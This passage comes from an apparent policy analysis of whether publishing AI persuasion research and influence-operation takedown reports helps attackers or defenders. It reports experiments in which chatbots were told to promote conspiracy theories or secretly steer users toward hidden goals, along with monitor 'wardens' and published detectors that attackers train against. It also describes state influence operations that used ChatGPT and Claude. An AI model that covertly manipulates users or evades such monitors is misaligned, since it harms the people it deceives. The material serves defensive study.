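The report may still have influenced attackers. A criminal who doubted that AI could run an attack may have decided to try after reading that a state agency had managed it. To find out, investigators would need evidence that attackers had read the report or copied something found only in it. Anthropic is well placed to look for this evidence because it can examine what attackers ask Claude to do.

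Its September report describes a criminal group that, while attacking particular companies, appeared to collect reports that security researchers had submitted through bug bounty programmes, which pay people for finding flaws. This is much more direct evidence that attackers read security research than one event following another. There is no comparable evidence for the November report, so the link remains unproven.

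### Why the record is incomplete

Each of these cases became well known because someone suspected that attackers had adopted, or soon would adopt, a published technique, so the cases can't show how often attackers adopt published techniques. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers publish 200 manipulation techniques, attackers adopt 20, and investigators catch five. The record would contain the same five cases if researchers had published 1,000 techniques and attackers had adopted only those five. The adoption rate is 10% in the first situation and 0.5% in the second.

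Adoption is visible only when someone detects it, and successful attackers are the least likely to be caught. Sehgal and colleagues' study shows how much ordinary checks can miss. Researchers approved 99.6% of the submissions that had ChatGPT's help, almost exactly the rate for the rest. Among the submissions with a payment decision, 60 came from workers whose chats showed that the study had banned AI, and researchers paid for all of them. A count based on rejected work would have found almost none of the assistance.

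The misuse that investigators find also depends on what they look for. *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* used a detector designed for the faces on one website, so it could easily miss faces from other generators. Anthropic chose the cases in its September report because they were notable or new, and says they are not typical misuse.

Publishing a technique can make its later use easier to spot. Defenders can build a detector for a published technique and investigators have a name for it, whereas one that an operator invents and keeps private may go unrecognised for years. The known cases may therefore overstate the share of manipulation that relies on published techniques, even though many uses of those techniques also go unrecorded.

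Companies don't report that attackers ignored a paper, so findings that nobody used go unrecorded. A fairer study would list published techniques at the start, whether or not anyone expected trouble from them, and follow each one for several years. It would also need a way to find uses that existing checks miss. Sehgal and colleagues did this by asking workers for their chat histories, but attackers will not share theirs. AI companies could search their own records for many of the techniques, though they would not see attackers who run models on their own computers.

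## Estimating what defenders can do with a finding

Publication helps defenders only if a defence works and reaches the people at risk (s and r in the weighing formula), and also depends on the published finding. If a company could protect its users just as well without knowing about the worries trick, publishing the trick wouldn't help it.

### Changing how models behave

AI companies can train or instruct their models not to mislead people. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested how much difference this makes in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with an AI that the researchers had told to argue for or against it.

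OpenAI's GPT-4o lowered belief in the theory by 11 to 13 points on a 100-point scale when arguing against it. The table shows the results when the researchers told various models to promote the theory.

| Model | How often it tried to promote the theory | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 97% | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 97% | +11.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate information | 85% | +4.6 |
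| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 |

GPT-4o was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them, and its standard safeguards made little difference. Telling it to use only accurate information cut the increase in belief by about two-thirds, without significantly weakening its arguments against the theories. The increase shrank partly because the model sometimes argued against the theory once it began to present accurate facts. When it still promoted the theory, it had only 64% of its usual effect.

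GPT-5.2 needed no such instruction. The researchers had given it permission to invent evidence, but it usually argued against the theory anyway.

A company doesn't need persuasion research to tell a model to be accurate, and GPT-5.2 already behaved this way when the researchers tested it. The comparison between models is the useful part for the other companies, because it shows that their models readily did something a competitor's model mostly would not.

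Such changes protect people only from attackers who use the changed model. An attacker can instead download an open-weight model and leave out the instruction about accuracy or remove safeguards with further training, as in the first experiment.

Corrections can help regardless of which model an attacker used. After the AI had promoted a theory, participants learned that it had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell to 5.8 points below its starting level in the first experiment and 3.2 points below in the second. But these corrections came immediately and addressed the exact claims each person had heard. The target of a covert operation may never receive a correction. To write one, defenders would need to know what the operation had told people, which they can't learn from a paper about techniques.

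### Warning people in advance

A warning can protect people even from an attacker's own chatbot if they read it before the conversation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed political topics with an AI that tried to change their minds. Some participants first read a few sentences explaining that people can prompt AI models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side of an issue. This general warning reduced the change in views by 46%.

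In the second experiment, another group also learned which way the AI would argue. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points and the more specific one by 3.5, a difference well within chance. Almost all of the benefit therefore came from knowing that chatbots can manipulate, which is already public knowledge, rather than from knowing the AI's particular aim.

Getting the warning to enough people is a bigger problem. In the *Science* study of 19 models, the best instructions made an AI up to 27% more persuasive. If the warning reduces persuasion by the same 46% when an AI uses those instructions, it would have to reach about 46% of the people attackers talk to to cancel that gain, since 1.27 × (1 − 0.46 × 0.46) is about 1. AI companies could show the warning in their own chat windows, but someone running a fake account would not. Participants also read the warning just before the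 conversation, so the experiments don't show how well it works a month later or after people have seen it many times.

Inoculation, also called prebunking, tries to give longer protection. It warns people about a manipulative technique and shows them a weakened example, so that they can recognise the real thing later. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, followed its effects in five experiments with 11,759 people:

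- A text about misinformation on climate science had an effect of 0.74 standard deviations straight away, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days.
- A game in which players spread made-up misinformation started at 0.78. After nine days the effect was 0.24, too uncertain to distinguish from zero.
- A short video about emotional manipulation could remain effective for a month.

How much people remembered best predicted how long the protection lasted. Among people who reread the climate text after eight days, the effect was 0.48 at 29 days, although this was not clearly better than after a single reading. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, puts the duration at a week or more, or at least three months with reminders.

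Inoculation can reach many people cheaply. Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues ran a campaign aimed at 375,597 young British Instagram users (*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, 2026). Their 19-second video warned about scaremongering and illustrated it with an invented headline linking yoga to cancer. In a later quiz, 60% of those who had seen the video recognised emotional manipulation in a headline, compared with 38% of a control group. The gap was about the same five months later. Showing the video cost $8.25 per thousand views, so ten million views would cost $82,500.

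Those results probably overstate the video's effect. Only about 1% of the users invited to take the quiz responded, and Instagram's advertising system prevented full randomisation. Only people who watched at least half of the video counted as treated, so the treated group may have been more interested in the subject from the start. An earlier randomised trial on YouTube found a smaller improvement of 5% to 10% within a day. Recognising a technique in a quiz is also only a first step towards resisting it.

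Another limitation of the Instagram quiz was that its only headline was manipulative, so people who had become suspicious of everything would have passed too. This matters because, in an experiment with 1,305 participants, warnings about the threat of misinformation appeared to make people more distrustful of authentic news.

Inoculation may avoid this problem. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that inoculation games and videos made participants better at telling reliable news from unreliable news without making them more sceptical in general. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of an earlier reanalysis, which covered only eight studies. An independent check would be useful because some of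 the researchers behind the larger review helped develop inoculation, but that review has considerably broader evidence than the earlier one.

There is less evidence on warnings about AI. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in trust in generative AI after their warning, but they did not test whether it also made people resist honest and accurate arguments. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes a more demanding exercise in which people play the part of a language model in training. Participants became more resistant to potentially manipulative persuasion but viewed ethical AI recommendations more favourably, which is closer to what defenders want.

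An inoculation needs some detail about the technique. A video about the worries trick, for example, would have to describe the trick but wouldn't need the instructions that make a chatbot do it well.

### Exposing manipulation during a conversation

Defenders can also step in while manipulation is happening. In the experiment reported in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

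After the chatbot's third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the interface tagged each reply that used a manipulative tactic. Users could click on a reply to see the tactic's name, the words that expressed it, how it might be affecting them and what hidden aim it might serve. These participants moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's aim, 78% less than the 15.3 points for those who saw no disclosures.

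That is more than the 46% from Orchinik and Rand's general warning, but naming tactics may not be the reason. The two experiments used different chatbots and topics. The notice in the DISARM interface was also a general warning, and the team tested it together with the tags and explanations, so the notice alone may have provided much of the protection.

About 40% of the messages from people who saw the disclosures continued the conversation without any resistance. The disclosures lowered people's opinion of the chatbot's ethics and intentions more than they lowered people's willingness to follow its advice.

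Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested a simpler arrangement in which a second AI, called a warden, reads the conversation and privately advises the user when it suspects manipulation. In their study, 120 people made decisions such as whom to hire or where to invest, with help from an AI that was sometimes secretly steering them. The steering succeeded 65% of the time without a warden and 30% of the time with one. The warden was an ordinary commercial model, weaker than the one it monitored.

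The warden also raised false alarms. When the assistant was honest, having a warden made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to reach the right decision. In the hiring task, the warden too often flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering.

This harm could exceed the benefit in everyday use. A warden prevents 35 bad decisions per 100 manipulative conversations and spoils 8.6 good ones per 100 honest conversations. If all decisions matter equally, it does more good than harm only when at least about a fifth of conversations are manipulative, and the share in ordinary use is presumably far lower. The calculation somewhat overstates the harm, because some people who turned down an honest request offered a sensible alternative, such as sharing one file instead of a whole folder. A warden makes more sense where manipulation is likely or a mistake would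 do serious harm.

### Detecting manipulation automatically

The DISARM interface got its tags from the manipulative chatbot itself. Before each reply, the chatbot recorded which tactic it planned to use, and the interface showed that plan to the user. Defenders rarely have this advantage, because an attacker's chatbot will not provide its plan.

The team also tried to identify tactics from the text alone. Two researchers and an AI classifier labelled the same 100 replies. The researchers' agreement with each other was between 0.35 and 0.49, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The classifier's agreement with the researchers was between 0.01 and 0.11, so the team abandoned it.

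Wachowiak and colleagues' warden used only the text of the conversation, and it did help people. It may be easier to notice that someone is steering a conversation than to name the tactic. If so, defenders don't need all the detail in published lists of tactics, especially since people struggle to agree on the labels.

Checking facts is another way to detect manipulation, but attackers can evade it by choosing true facts that support a false conclusion. In Costello and colleagues' first two experiments, even the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory raised belief by about 11 points. A fact-checker that forced attackers to tell the truth would still limit the harm, because GPT-4o was about a third less effective at promoting theories when instructed to be accurate.

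Attackers can also practise against a published detector, as the specialist who evaded Zhang and colleagues' survey tests did. A general warning is less vulnerable to this because it doesn't depend on spotting a particular pattern.

### Rules and company policies

Companies can often enforce rules with even less technical detail. OpenAI restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and it can enforce that restriction without knowing which arguments persuade voters best. Facebook could remove the BL network for its accounts' behaviour without knowing how the fake faces were made. But a company's rules cover only its own services. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant organisations provide similar protection.

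Research findings can also influence which dangers a company tests for before it releases a model. Google DeepMind and OpenAI list these dangers in their safety frameworks, and they have moved in opposite directions on manipulation.

Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its AI risk document in September 2025. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the threshold covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. The April 2026 version keeps manipulation as one of three areas of misuse, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Before publicly releasing a model that reaches the threshold, the company must judge that its safeguards have made the risk acceptable. It can consider what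 other public models already allow, a form of counterfactual possession.

Google DeepMind's manipulation tests rely on its own research. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) explains that the company's tests of its models, including Gemini 3 Pro, are based on nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues. In those studies, success at manipulating people in one area did not predict success in another, so a model that is bad at manipulating people about health still needs to be tested on finance. King calls the threshold "exploratory".

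OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, although its recent models had reached a "medium" risk level, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for the dangers it tracks most closely:

- There must be a plausible route from the AI's ability to severe harm.
- OpenAI must be able to measure the ability.
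- The harm must be severe, which means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm must be new, in that people could not already cause it in the same way with older tools.
- The harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

Persuasion is also missing from a second list of dangers that need more research. OpenAI says it handles persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its limits on campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations into misuse. In Fortune (2025), Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggested that the company might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected to dropping persuasion entirely. The framework was still in use in August 2026, when OpenAI cited it in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

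These criteria limit what further persuasion research could change. Even if an experiment showed that AI can shift an election by several points, a changed election result would not obviously count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition. The same experiment could matter much more to Google DeepMind, whose threshold is about changing beliefs and behaviour.

However, including manipulation in a safety framework does not guarantee protection. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google DeepMind tests for harmful manipulation, tried to promote the conspiracy theory in 88% of Costello and colleagues' conversations. GPT-5.2 did so in 21%, although OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework. Frameworks set limits for extreme dangers, so a model can mislead people when told to without exceeding those limits.

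Company tests can also mislead when an AI plays the victim. *Train Yourself as an LLM* suggests that such tests may overestimate how easily people give in, at least in an OpenAI scenario where one AI tries to get money from another. The warden research suggests the opposite, because manipulative models achieved their aims in 35% of simulated conversations but 65% of those with people, although the simulations covered more scenarios. Companies can therefore use published experiments with human participants to check their automated tests.

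### Which published details defenders have used

Researchers who build defences have made the most direct use of published attack methods. The DISARM team adapted its manipulative chatbot from an earlier study by Jocelyn Shen and colleagues, and reused that study's 17 tactics and the statements that had produced the largest changes in belief. The team could then test its interface against a realistic opponent. But it could probably have built a manipulative chatbot without the earlier study. Wachowiak and colleagues simply told a model to pursue a hidden goal while staying in character, and the model succeeded about two-thirds of the time.

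Defenders have also used transcripts. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, draw on published conversations from a 2024 experiment in which an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. They found that some people resisted because they thought the chatbot was naive or too trusting of official sources, which an average effect could not have shown. The finding could help defenders write better corrections, but an attacker could use it to make a chatbot seem less gullible. Wardle and colleagues want researchers to be more open about prompts and transcripts, despite the risk to privacy.

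Results about who resists persuasion have also helped defenders, and they give attackers less to copy. Orchinik and Rand designed their warning partly because earlier experiments had found that people who distrust AI are less persuaded by it.

Google DeepMind's published test materials are harder to judge. The company uses the tests itself, but it would have had them without publishing. The security value of publishing them depends on whether other developers run the tests and then change their models.

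The defences with the best evidence needed little of the detail that would help an attacker most. Warning people that chatbots can manipulate them, telling a model to be accurate and banning covert campaigning do not require the most persuasive instructions. An inoculation video needs only a description of the trick and a mild example. The exact instructions are mainly useful for testing whether a defence withstands a strong attack, which is a job for a few research teams and AI companies.

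## Publishing takedown reports on real influence operations

The people behind an influence operation can read the takedown report about it. They learn how investigators caught them, and some are pleased that anyone noticed. The report may also help a platform, an editor or another AI company recognise the operation. But a company can act against an operation without publishing anything, so the value of the report is separate from the value of the takedown.

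### How investigators make and use a report

An AI company usually starts an investigation after noticing suspicious use of its own models. Many requests are ambiguous. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives the examples of translating a text or creating a website, which either an ordinary customer or a propagandist might want. Investigators therefore look for patterns that ordinary customers are unlikely to produce. Anthropic detected the French agency behind the 70 fake news sites after the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another. The sites also shared hosting, which let investigators trace them all to one Claude account.

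The company then bans the accounts. A ban slows the operator down but may not end the operation, because the operator can sign up again. One person in Bangladesh, who mass-produced fake political news for rural viewers, rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Anthropic expects further attempts and has built automated detection based on the operation's patterns.

Next, the company privately sends indicators to the platforms where the material appeared, and sometimes to other AI companies and the authorities. The recipients can remove accounts or start their own investigations. Finally, the company publishes a report on who it thinks ran the operation, how it worked and how far it spread. Journalists, academics and government agencies may check the report and add to its findings.

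### What the public text adds

Bans and private sharing do not require publication, so their benefits do not count towards the security value of publishing. If a platform removes 250 fake accounts because Anthropic sent it a list, it would have done so without a public report.

Publishing a takedown report can reach defenders whom the company would not have contacted. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described an Iranian operation, Bogus Bylines, that placed articles in online publications under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI did not name the publications, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). Journalists soon identified some of them. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that NBC News found at least 21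 articles by four of the fake authors on the British site Middle East Monitor, which has since taken down the authors' pages. A private message to the site's editors might have had the same result. One invented author's posts in the community section of Daily Kos, an American site, stayed up.

Publication can also alert people whose names an operation has used without their knowledge. In August 2026, OpenAI reported on the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank that Russian operators were promoting. Fortune (2026) then contacted an author listed on the institute's website, who had not known it was using her name. The institute maintained that it was a legitimate think tank. A public accusation at least lets the accused respond, which they may not be able to do if companies only exchange lists privately.

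Investigators can also connect cases by reading one another's reports. OpenAI used a public report by Anthropic to link an operation to A2Z, one of OpenAI's earlier cases. In September 2026, Anthropic traced the radio operation in the Central African Republic to Politology, a Russian organisation that grew out of the Wagner Group. A month later, as Antoniuk reports, OpenAI found signs that the same organisation was behind a campaign in Latin America. The two companies could have shared their findings privately, but then journalists and researchers in the affected countries would not have seen the connection.

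The main drawback of publishing these details is that operators learn what exposed them. Some mistakes are easy to correct. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) cites as one clue an article on the Burke Institute's website about Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Germans call the alliance the traffic-light coalition, and "svetofor" is Russian for traffic light. An operator who reads this can have a native speaker or a better AI model check the next article. Moving 70 websites to separate hosting takes more money and effort, so revealing that shared hosting exposed them helps operators less.

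Operators do not always learn from such reports. By February 2026, OpenAI had disclosed that work reports exposed the operation linked to Chinese law enforcement. The Russians behind the Latin American campaign, which OpenAI calls Dark Clark, still used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, including one about an action they said they had taken in May. Darren Linvill, the Clemson researcher who studied Storm-1516, told NPR that using ChatGPT as a shortcut for these reports helped get them caught.

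### Stop News before and after exposure

OpenAI first reported on Stop News, a Russian operation that seemed to be run by a marketing company, in October 2024. The operation ran websites that posed as news outlets in Africa and Britain, and made an unusually large number of AI images. OpenAI banned the accounts and rated the operation Category Three on the Breakout Scale, largely because several British websites appeared to have formed "information partnerships" with it.

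VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, later observed that the operation's use of AI images had "fallen drastically" since Meta and OpenAI published their reports. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) quotes this finding and reports that the operators returned to ChatGPT to produce material for the same fake outlets, but now mostly asked for text. Some of it criticised France and the United States in Africa and praised Russia, and some attacked Ukraine and its supporters.

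Much of the new effort went into short videos. An operator would paste a long Russian text into ChatGPT, ask for a video script, have it translated into French, and then request hashtags and a description to help people find the video. In the most elaborate cases, the operators split a script into two-sentence pieces and asked for a video prompt for each, apparently to use with another company's model. Several videos featured an AI-generated newsreader.

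The audience remained small. The main X account had 172 followers in August 2025, and no post had more than four reposts. The YouTube and TikTok channels with the newsreader had about 1,900 followers each. One TikTok video reached 63,300 views, but OpenAI found no sign that news outlets cited the videos or that people shared the YouTube ones.

Exposure did not deter these operators. A year later they were working under the same brand and using the services of the company that had exposed them.

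OpenAI's report may have changed the operators' methods, although VIGINUM's observation alone cannot establish this. OpenAI also banned their accounts, which could have reduced the number of images. But the operators later regained access to ChatGPT and still seldom asked for images, so the ban doesn't fully explain the change. They may have decided that AI images had become a giveaway, or found that videos attracted more viewers. Some of the new channels did not carry the Stop News name, perhaps because the operators thought people now recognised it.

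This was at best a modest gain for defenders. The operators had to combine several tools to make their videos, which presumably took more work, but anyone who had learned to spot the operation by its images had to start again.

Publication was more useful for correcting OpenAI's mistake. VIGINUM and independent researchers showed that the partnerships with British websites were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws in the sites to add material without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI therefore lowered its rating of the operation to Category Two. If OpenAI had shared its findings only with other companies, the independent researchers would have had no published assessment to check. Their work also identified flaws that the websites' administrators could fix, as happens when software flaws are disclosed.

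The error mattered because a high rating makes an operator look effective. Until OpenAI corrected the rating, a marketing company that sold influence could have shown clients an American AI company's assessment that its work had reached real audiences.

### The operations reported in 2026

OpenAI published cases in June, August and October 2026, and Anthropic described nine in September. The table lists most of them, roughly from the smallest reach to the largest. The ratings for the two October operations come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

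| Operation | Method | Observed reach | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech and Tariffs (OpenAI) | Comments and cartoons from fake X accounts | Little or no engagement | One |
| Data Center Bandwagon (OpenAI) | Fake Americans complaining about electricity prices | No meaningful spread | No separate rating |
| French agency (Anthropic) | Fake news sites with matching X accounts | No spread beyond the network | Two |
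| Malaysian election platform (Anthropic) | About a thousand fake X accounts and a fake news site | No evidence of spread to real communities | Two |
| Bogus Bylines, comments (OpenAI) | Batches of social media comments | Few likes, views or replies | Two |
| Burke Institute (OpenAI) | A fake think tank promoted on social media | Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers each | Low Three |
| Bangladeshi fake news (Anthropic) | Mass-produced videos | Matching videos on several channels | Three |
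| Iranian state bodies (Anthropic) | Propaganda disguised as independent voices | Sympathetic channels on several platforms | Three |
| Central African radio (Anthropic) | Scripts for a local station | Daily broadcasts, with coverage by local outlets | Four |
| Bogus Bylines, articles (OpenAI) | Articles pitched to real editors | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | Four |
| Dark Clark (OpenAI) | Forged documents, a fake research centre and impersonation | Foreign press coverage and a politician's reaction | Five |

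An influence campaign may depend very little on AI. In the Burke Institute campaign, the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the institute's website, which claimed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the site and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some with false authors. One copied article on migration was attributed to an Australian professor of food science. The site also had a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. The promotional posts reached few people, but they led OpenAI to the rest of the operation.

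Dark Clark used people who did not know whom they were working for. Its Social Research Center employed researchers in Latin America who, as far as OpenAI could tell, conducted their studies in good faith. Much of the published work was their own rather than AI-generated. The operators separately used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings.

Bot Mutiny reports that Dark Clark was the first operation OpenAI had rated Category Five. NPR describes it as the widest-reaching operation OpenAI had come across, because a political figure responded. The operators said they had impersonated an education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Many Poles revile Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader, because his movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that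 one school had held such an event, and a Polish site wrote about it. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera.

The rating therefore reflects the spread of one fake and provides little evidence about the rest of the campaign. It also depends partly on the operators' claim that they were responsible. OpenAI found news stories that matched their account, but found that they had also taken credit for other events they had nothing to do with.

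Operations that used an existing audience reached further than those that tried to build one from fake accounts. OpenAI draws this conclusion from the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years, and Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the material. The pattern partly reflects how the Breakout Scale is defined, since Category Four requires coverage outside social media, but the available audience figures also support it. The comments from Bogus Bylines drew almost no response, while one outlet that ran its articles had nearly two million Facebook followers, though many of them may never have seen the articles.

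A platform that privately receives a list of fake accounts can remove them, but it cannot stop an editor from accepting an article by an invented journalist. Small publications are too scattered for an AI company to brief them all, so a public warning probably adds more protection against Bogus Bylines than against a network of fake X accounts.

The ratings do not support fine comparisons. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels, although it found no evidence of an audience beyond those channels. OpenAI now places Stop News in Category Two because its videos did not break out to real communities, even though they drew tens of thousands of views. Reach can also be a poor guide to harm. In one of Anthropic's cases, operators cloned a real activist's account and used it to talk to his contacts inside Iran. Even a few such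 conversations could put someone in danger.

### How Doppelganger profited from publicity

Doppelganger is the best-documented case of an operation that benefited from exposure. Two Russian contractors, the Social Design Agency and Struktura, copied the websites of newspapers such as *Der Spiegel* and *The Washington Post*. A copy would contain one planted story, and its other links led to the real newspaper. The operators posted social media comments that linked to the copies. The Polish research institute OSW, citing US documents, reports that the Russian Presidential Administration led the effort.

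Researchers exposed the Doppelganger campaign soon after it started in 2022 and repeatedly afterwards. In August 2024, an anonymous source gave journalists about 3,000 of the Social Design Agency's files. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, studied the files and discussed his findings in *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024).

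The agency tracked its own press coverage, listing 163 reports in one spreadsheet. Staff translated foreign articles into Russian, sometimes including the newspapers' logos, and in some internal documents they boasted about being exposed before giving any figures on what the agency had done. A promotional video for the Presidential Administration mentioned the exposure, and the name Doppelganger, in its first sentence. Rid concludes that the agency's most important audience was its client in the Kremlin, and that anxious Western coverage gave the campaign its biggest boost.

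He explains the value of exposure by comparing two Russian operations from 2016. Military intelligence hacked and leaked emails from Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, and newspapers reported on the emails. Those articles would have been proof of the operation's success even if nobody had identified who was behind it. The Internet Research Agency, which ran fake social media accounts, had unimpressive engagement figures, and without exposure it would have had much less evidence of success.

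By this reasoning, publicity helps operations most when they reach almost nobody, and such operations make up much of what companies report. An operator with four reposts gains more from an international news story than one whose scripts already air on the radio every day.

The agency also survived the measures against it. The United States sanctioned it and its head, Ilya Gambashidze, in March 2024, as FinChannel reports. That September, the Justice Department seized 32 internet domains that the campaign had used, and newspapers began publishing the leaked files. Yet pdjukes, in *'Engineering Human Souls'*, describes files that connect the agency to what it called "cognitive strikes", which included vandalism and staged provocations. In one of them, Operation Pig's Head, severed pigs' heads marked with President Macron's name were left outside mosques in the Paris area in September 2025,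 a year after the domain seizures. The operation didn't need a cloned newspaper to get attention, because real newspapers were almost certain to cover it.

Reports that focus on one tactic may miss this kind of change. *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025) also used more than 3,000 leaked documents, but it assessed the capabilities of the whole agency and its network. The campaign's public name referred to its cloned websites, and anyone who watched only for those would have missed much of the agency's other work.

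### How strong the case against publicity is

The leaked files show that the agency used exposure to sell its services. They are weaker evidence that exposure brought in money, because they show how the agency presented itself, not how Kremlin officials chose what to fund.

The agency could also have boasted without Western researchers' help. According to FinChannel, the agency claimed credit in its records for a meme about President Zelenskyy that Elon Musk shared and that received 86,000 reshares. pdjukes describes another document, under which the German campaign would count as a success if the far-right party AfD reached 20% in the polls. A party's support can rise for many reasons, so a contractor with such a target can take credit for events it did not cause. If nobody had written about Doppelganger, the agency might have relied more on claims like these.

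The agency's activity figures also call for caution. CEPA, a think tank that studies Europe and Russia, reports that, according to the leaked files, the agency fabricated 33.9 million social media comments in the first four months of 2024. It had a little more than 100 employees, so each would have had to produce over 2,500 comments a day. Rid saw signs in the agency's logs that people were posting by hand, so either software posted far more of the comments than those logs suggest or the total is inflated.

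The harm from extra funding also depends on what the money buys. If publicity persuaded the Kremlin to spend more on cloned websites that few people visited, some of that money might otherwise have paid for something more effective. This is speculative, and it doesn't account for the fear that exaggerated coverage itself creates, which Rid counts as a real effect of the campaign.

Supporters of publication can reply that exposure also helped governments and companies act. Meta publicly named the two contractors in December 2022, and the European Union sanctioned them the following July. Public evidence makes it easier for a government to justify sanctions and for a hosting company to refuse a customer. But the order of events does not show that the sanctions depended on publication. The FBI had its own copies of internal documents from the agency and could have acted on those.

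Rid thinks that both too little exposure and too much help the operator, and that exposure works best when it takes away infrastructure, as the domain seizures did. The leak of the agency's files also exposed it and probably embarrassed it in front of its funders. A report that shows a contractor's incompetence or false claims gives it much less to boast about than one that warns of a powerful new threat.

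### Stories made for fact-checkers

Some operators try to get attention by sending fabricated stories to journalists and fact-checkers and asking them to investigate. In 2024 the Finnish company Check First described a pro-Russian campaign called Operation Overload, which targeted more than 800 organisations this way through emails and posts on X. The requests looked like messages from concerned members of the public. Checking the stories took time, and a published correction could show the fake to people who would otherwise never have seen it.

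A correction does more good when many of its readers have already seen the fake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people have seen a forged video and a newspaper's correction would reach 50,000 others. If 3% of those readers later remember the claim but forget that it was false, the correction misleads 1,500 people, more than had seen the video. If instead all 50,000 had already seen the video and 10,000 believed it, a correction that changed half of those minds would help 5,000 people without exposing anyone new to the fake.

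Even a successful correction may help an operator who only wants people to discuss a subject, which Linvill suspects is Storm-1516's aim. An operator can also report each official denial to a superior as proof that the target felt threatened. Some of Dark Clark's forgeries spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and such denials.

Fact-checkers can reduce this reward without ignoring the campaign. They can keep a private record of the fakes they receive, correct individual ones only after they have spread, and publish a single article about the tactic. Readers then learn how the operation works without seeing every story it invented. However, it is hard to judge early enough that a fake is spreading, and if fact-checkers wait until they are certain, most of the damage may be done before they publish a correction.

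### Reporting an operation without rewarding it

Rid suggests that journalists ask whether writing about an operation will give it more impact than it would otherwise have had. He also thinks there are more options than publishing or staying silent. Specialists who can act on the details may need to know about a tiny network, while the front page of a national newspaper should be reserved for operations that pose a serious risk to someone.

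Current reports contain some safeguards, such as a rating of reach, which can show readers that an elaborate operation had almost no audience. This works less well when the rating is high, because operators can boast about it. The operators of Dark Clark wrote reports to impress their superiors, and they could now add that OpenAI had given them its first Category Five rating. A company cannot honestly lower a rating to prevent such boasts, but it can explain that the rating rests on one incident and that the operators made false claims about others.

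Investigators can also avoid sending visitors to live material. Anthropic alters the web addresses it prints so that they can't be clicked, and provides archived copies of some posts. Specialists can still search for the addresses.

Publishers need to take similar care with operators' own figures. Anthropic reports that the Malaysian platform's dashboard recorded millions of interactions for one politician, but says it cannot verify the number. If a report repeated such a figure without that caveat, a company selling fake engagement could quote it as an independent endorsement.

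The name a report gives an operation may also matter. A memorable name helps journalists and investigators follow a case, but operators can also use it to promote themselves. The Social Design Agency was proud enough of the name "Doppelganger" to put it in a video for the Kremlin. Anthropic labels its cases with codes such as GTG-54002, which would be harder to boast about, while the name "Bogus Bylines" is both memorable and mocking.

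### What company reports leave out

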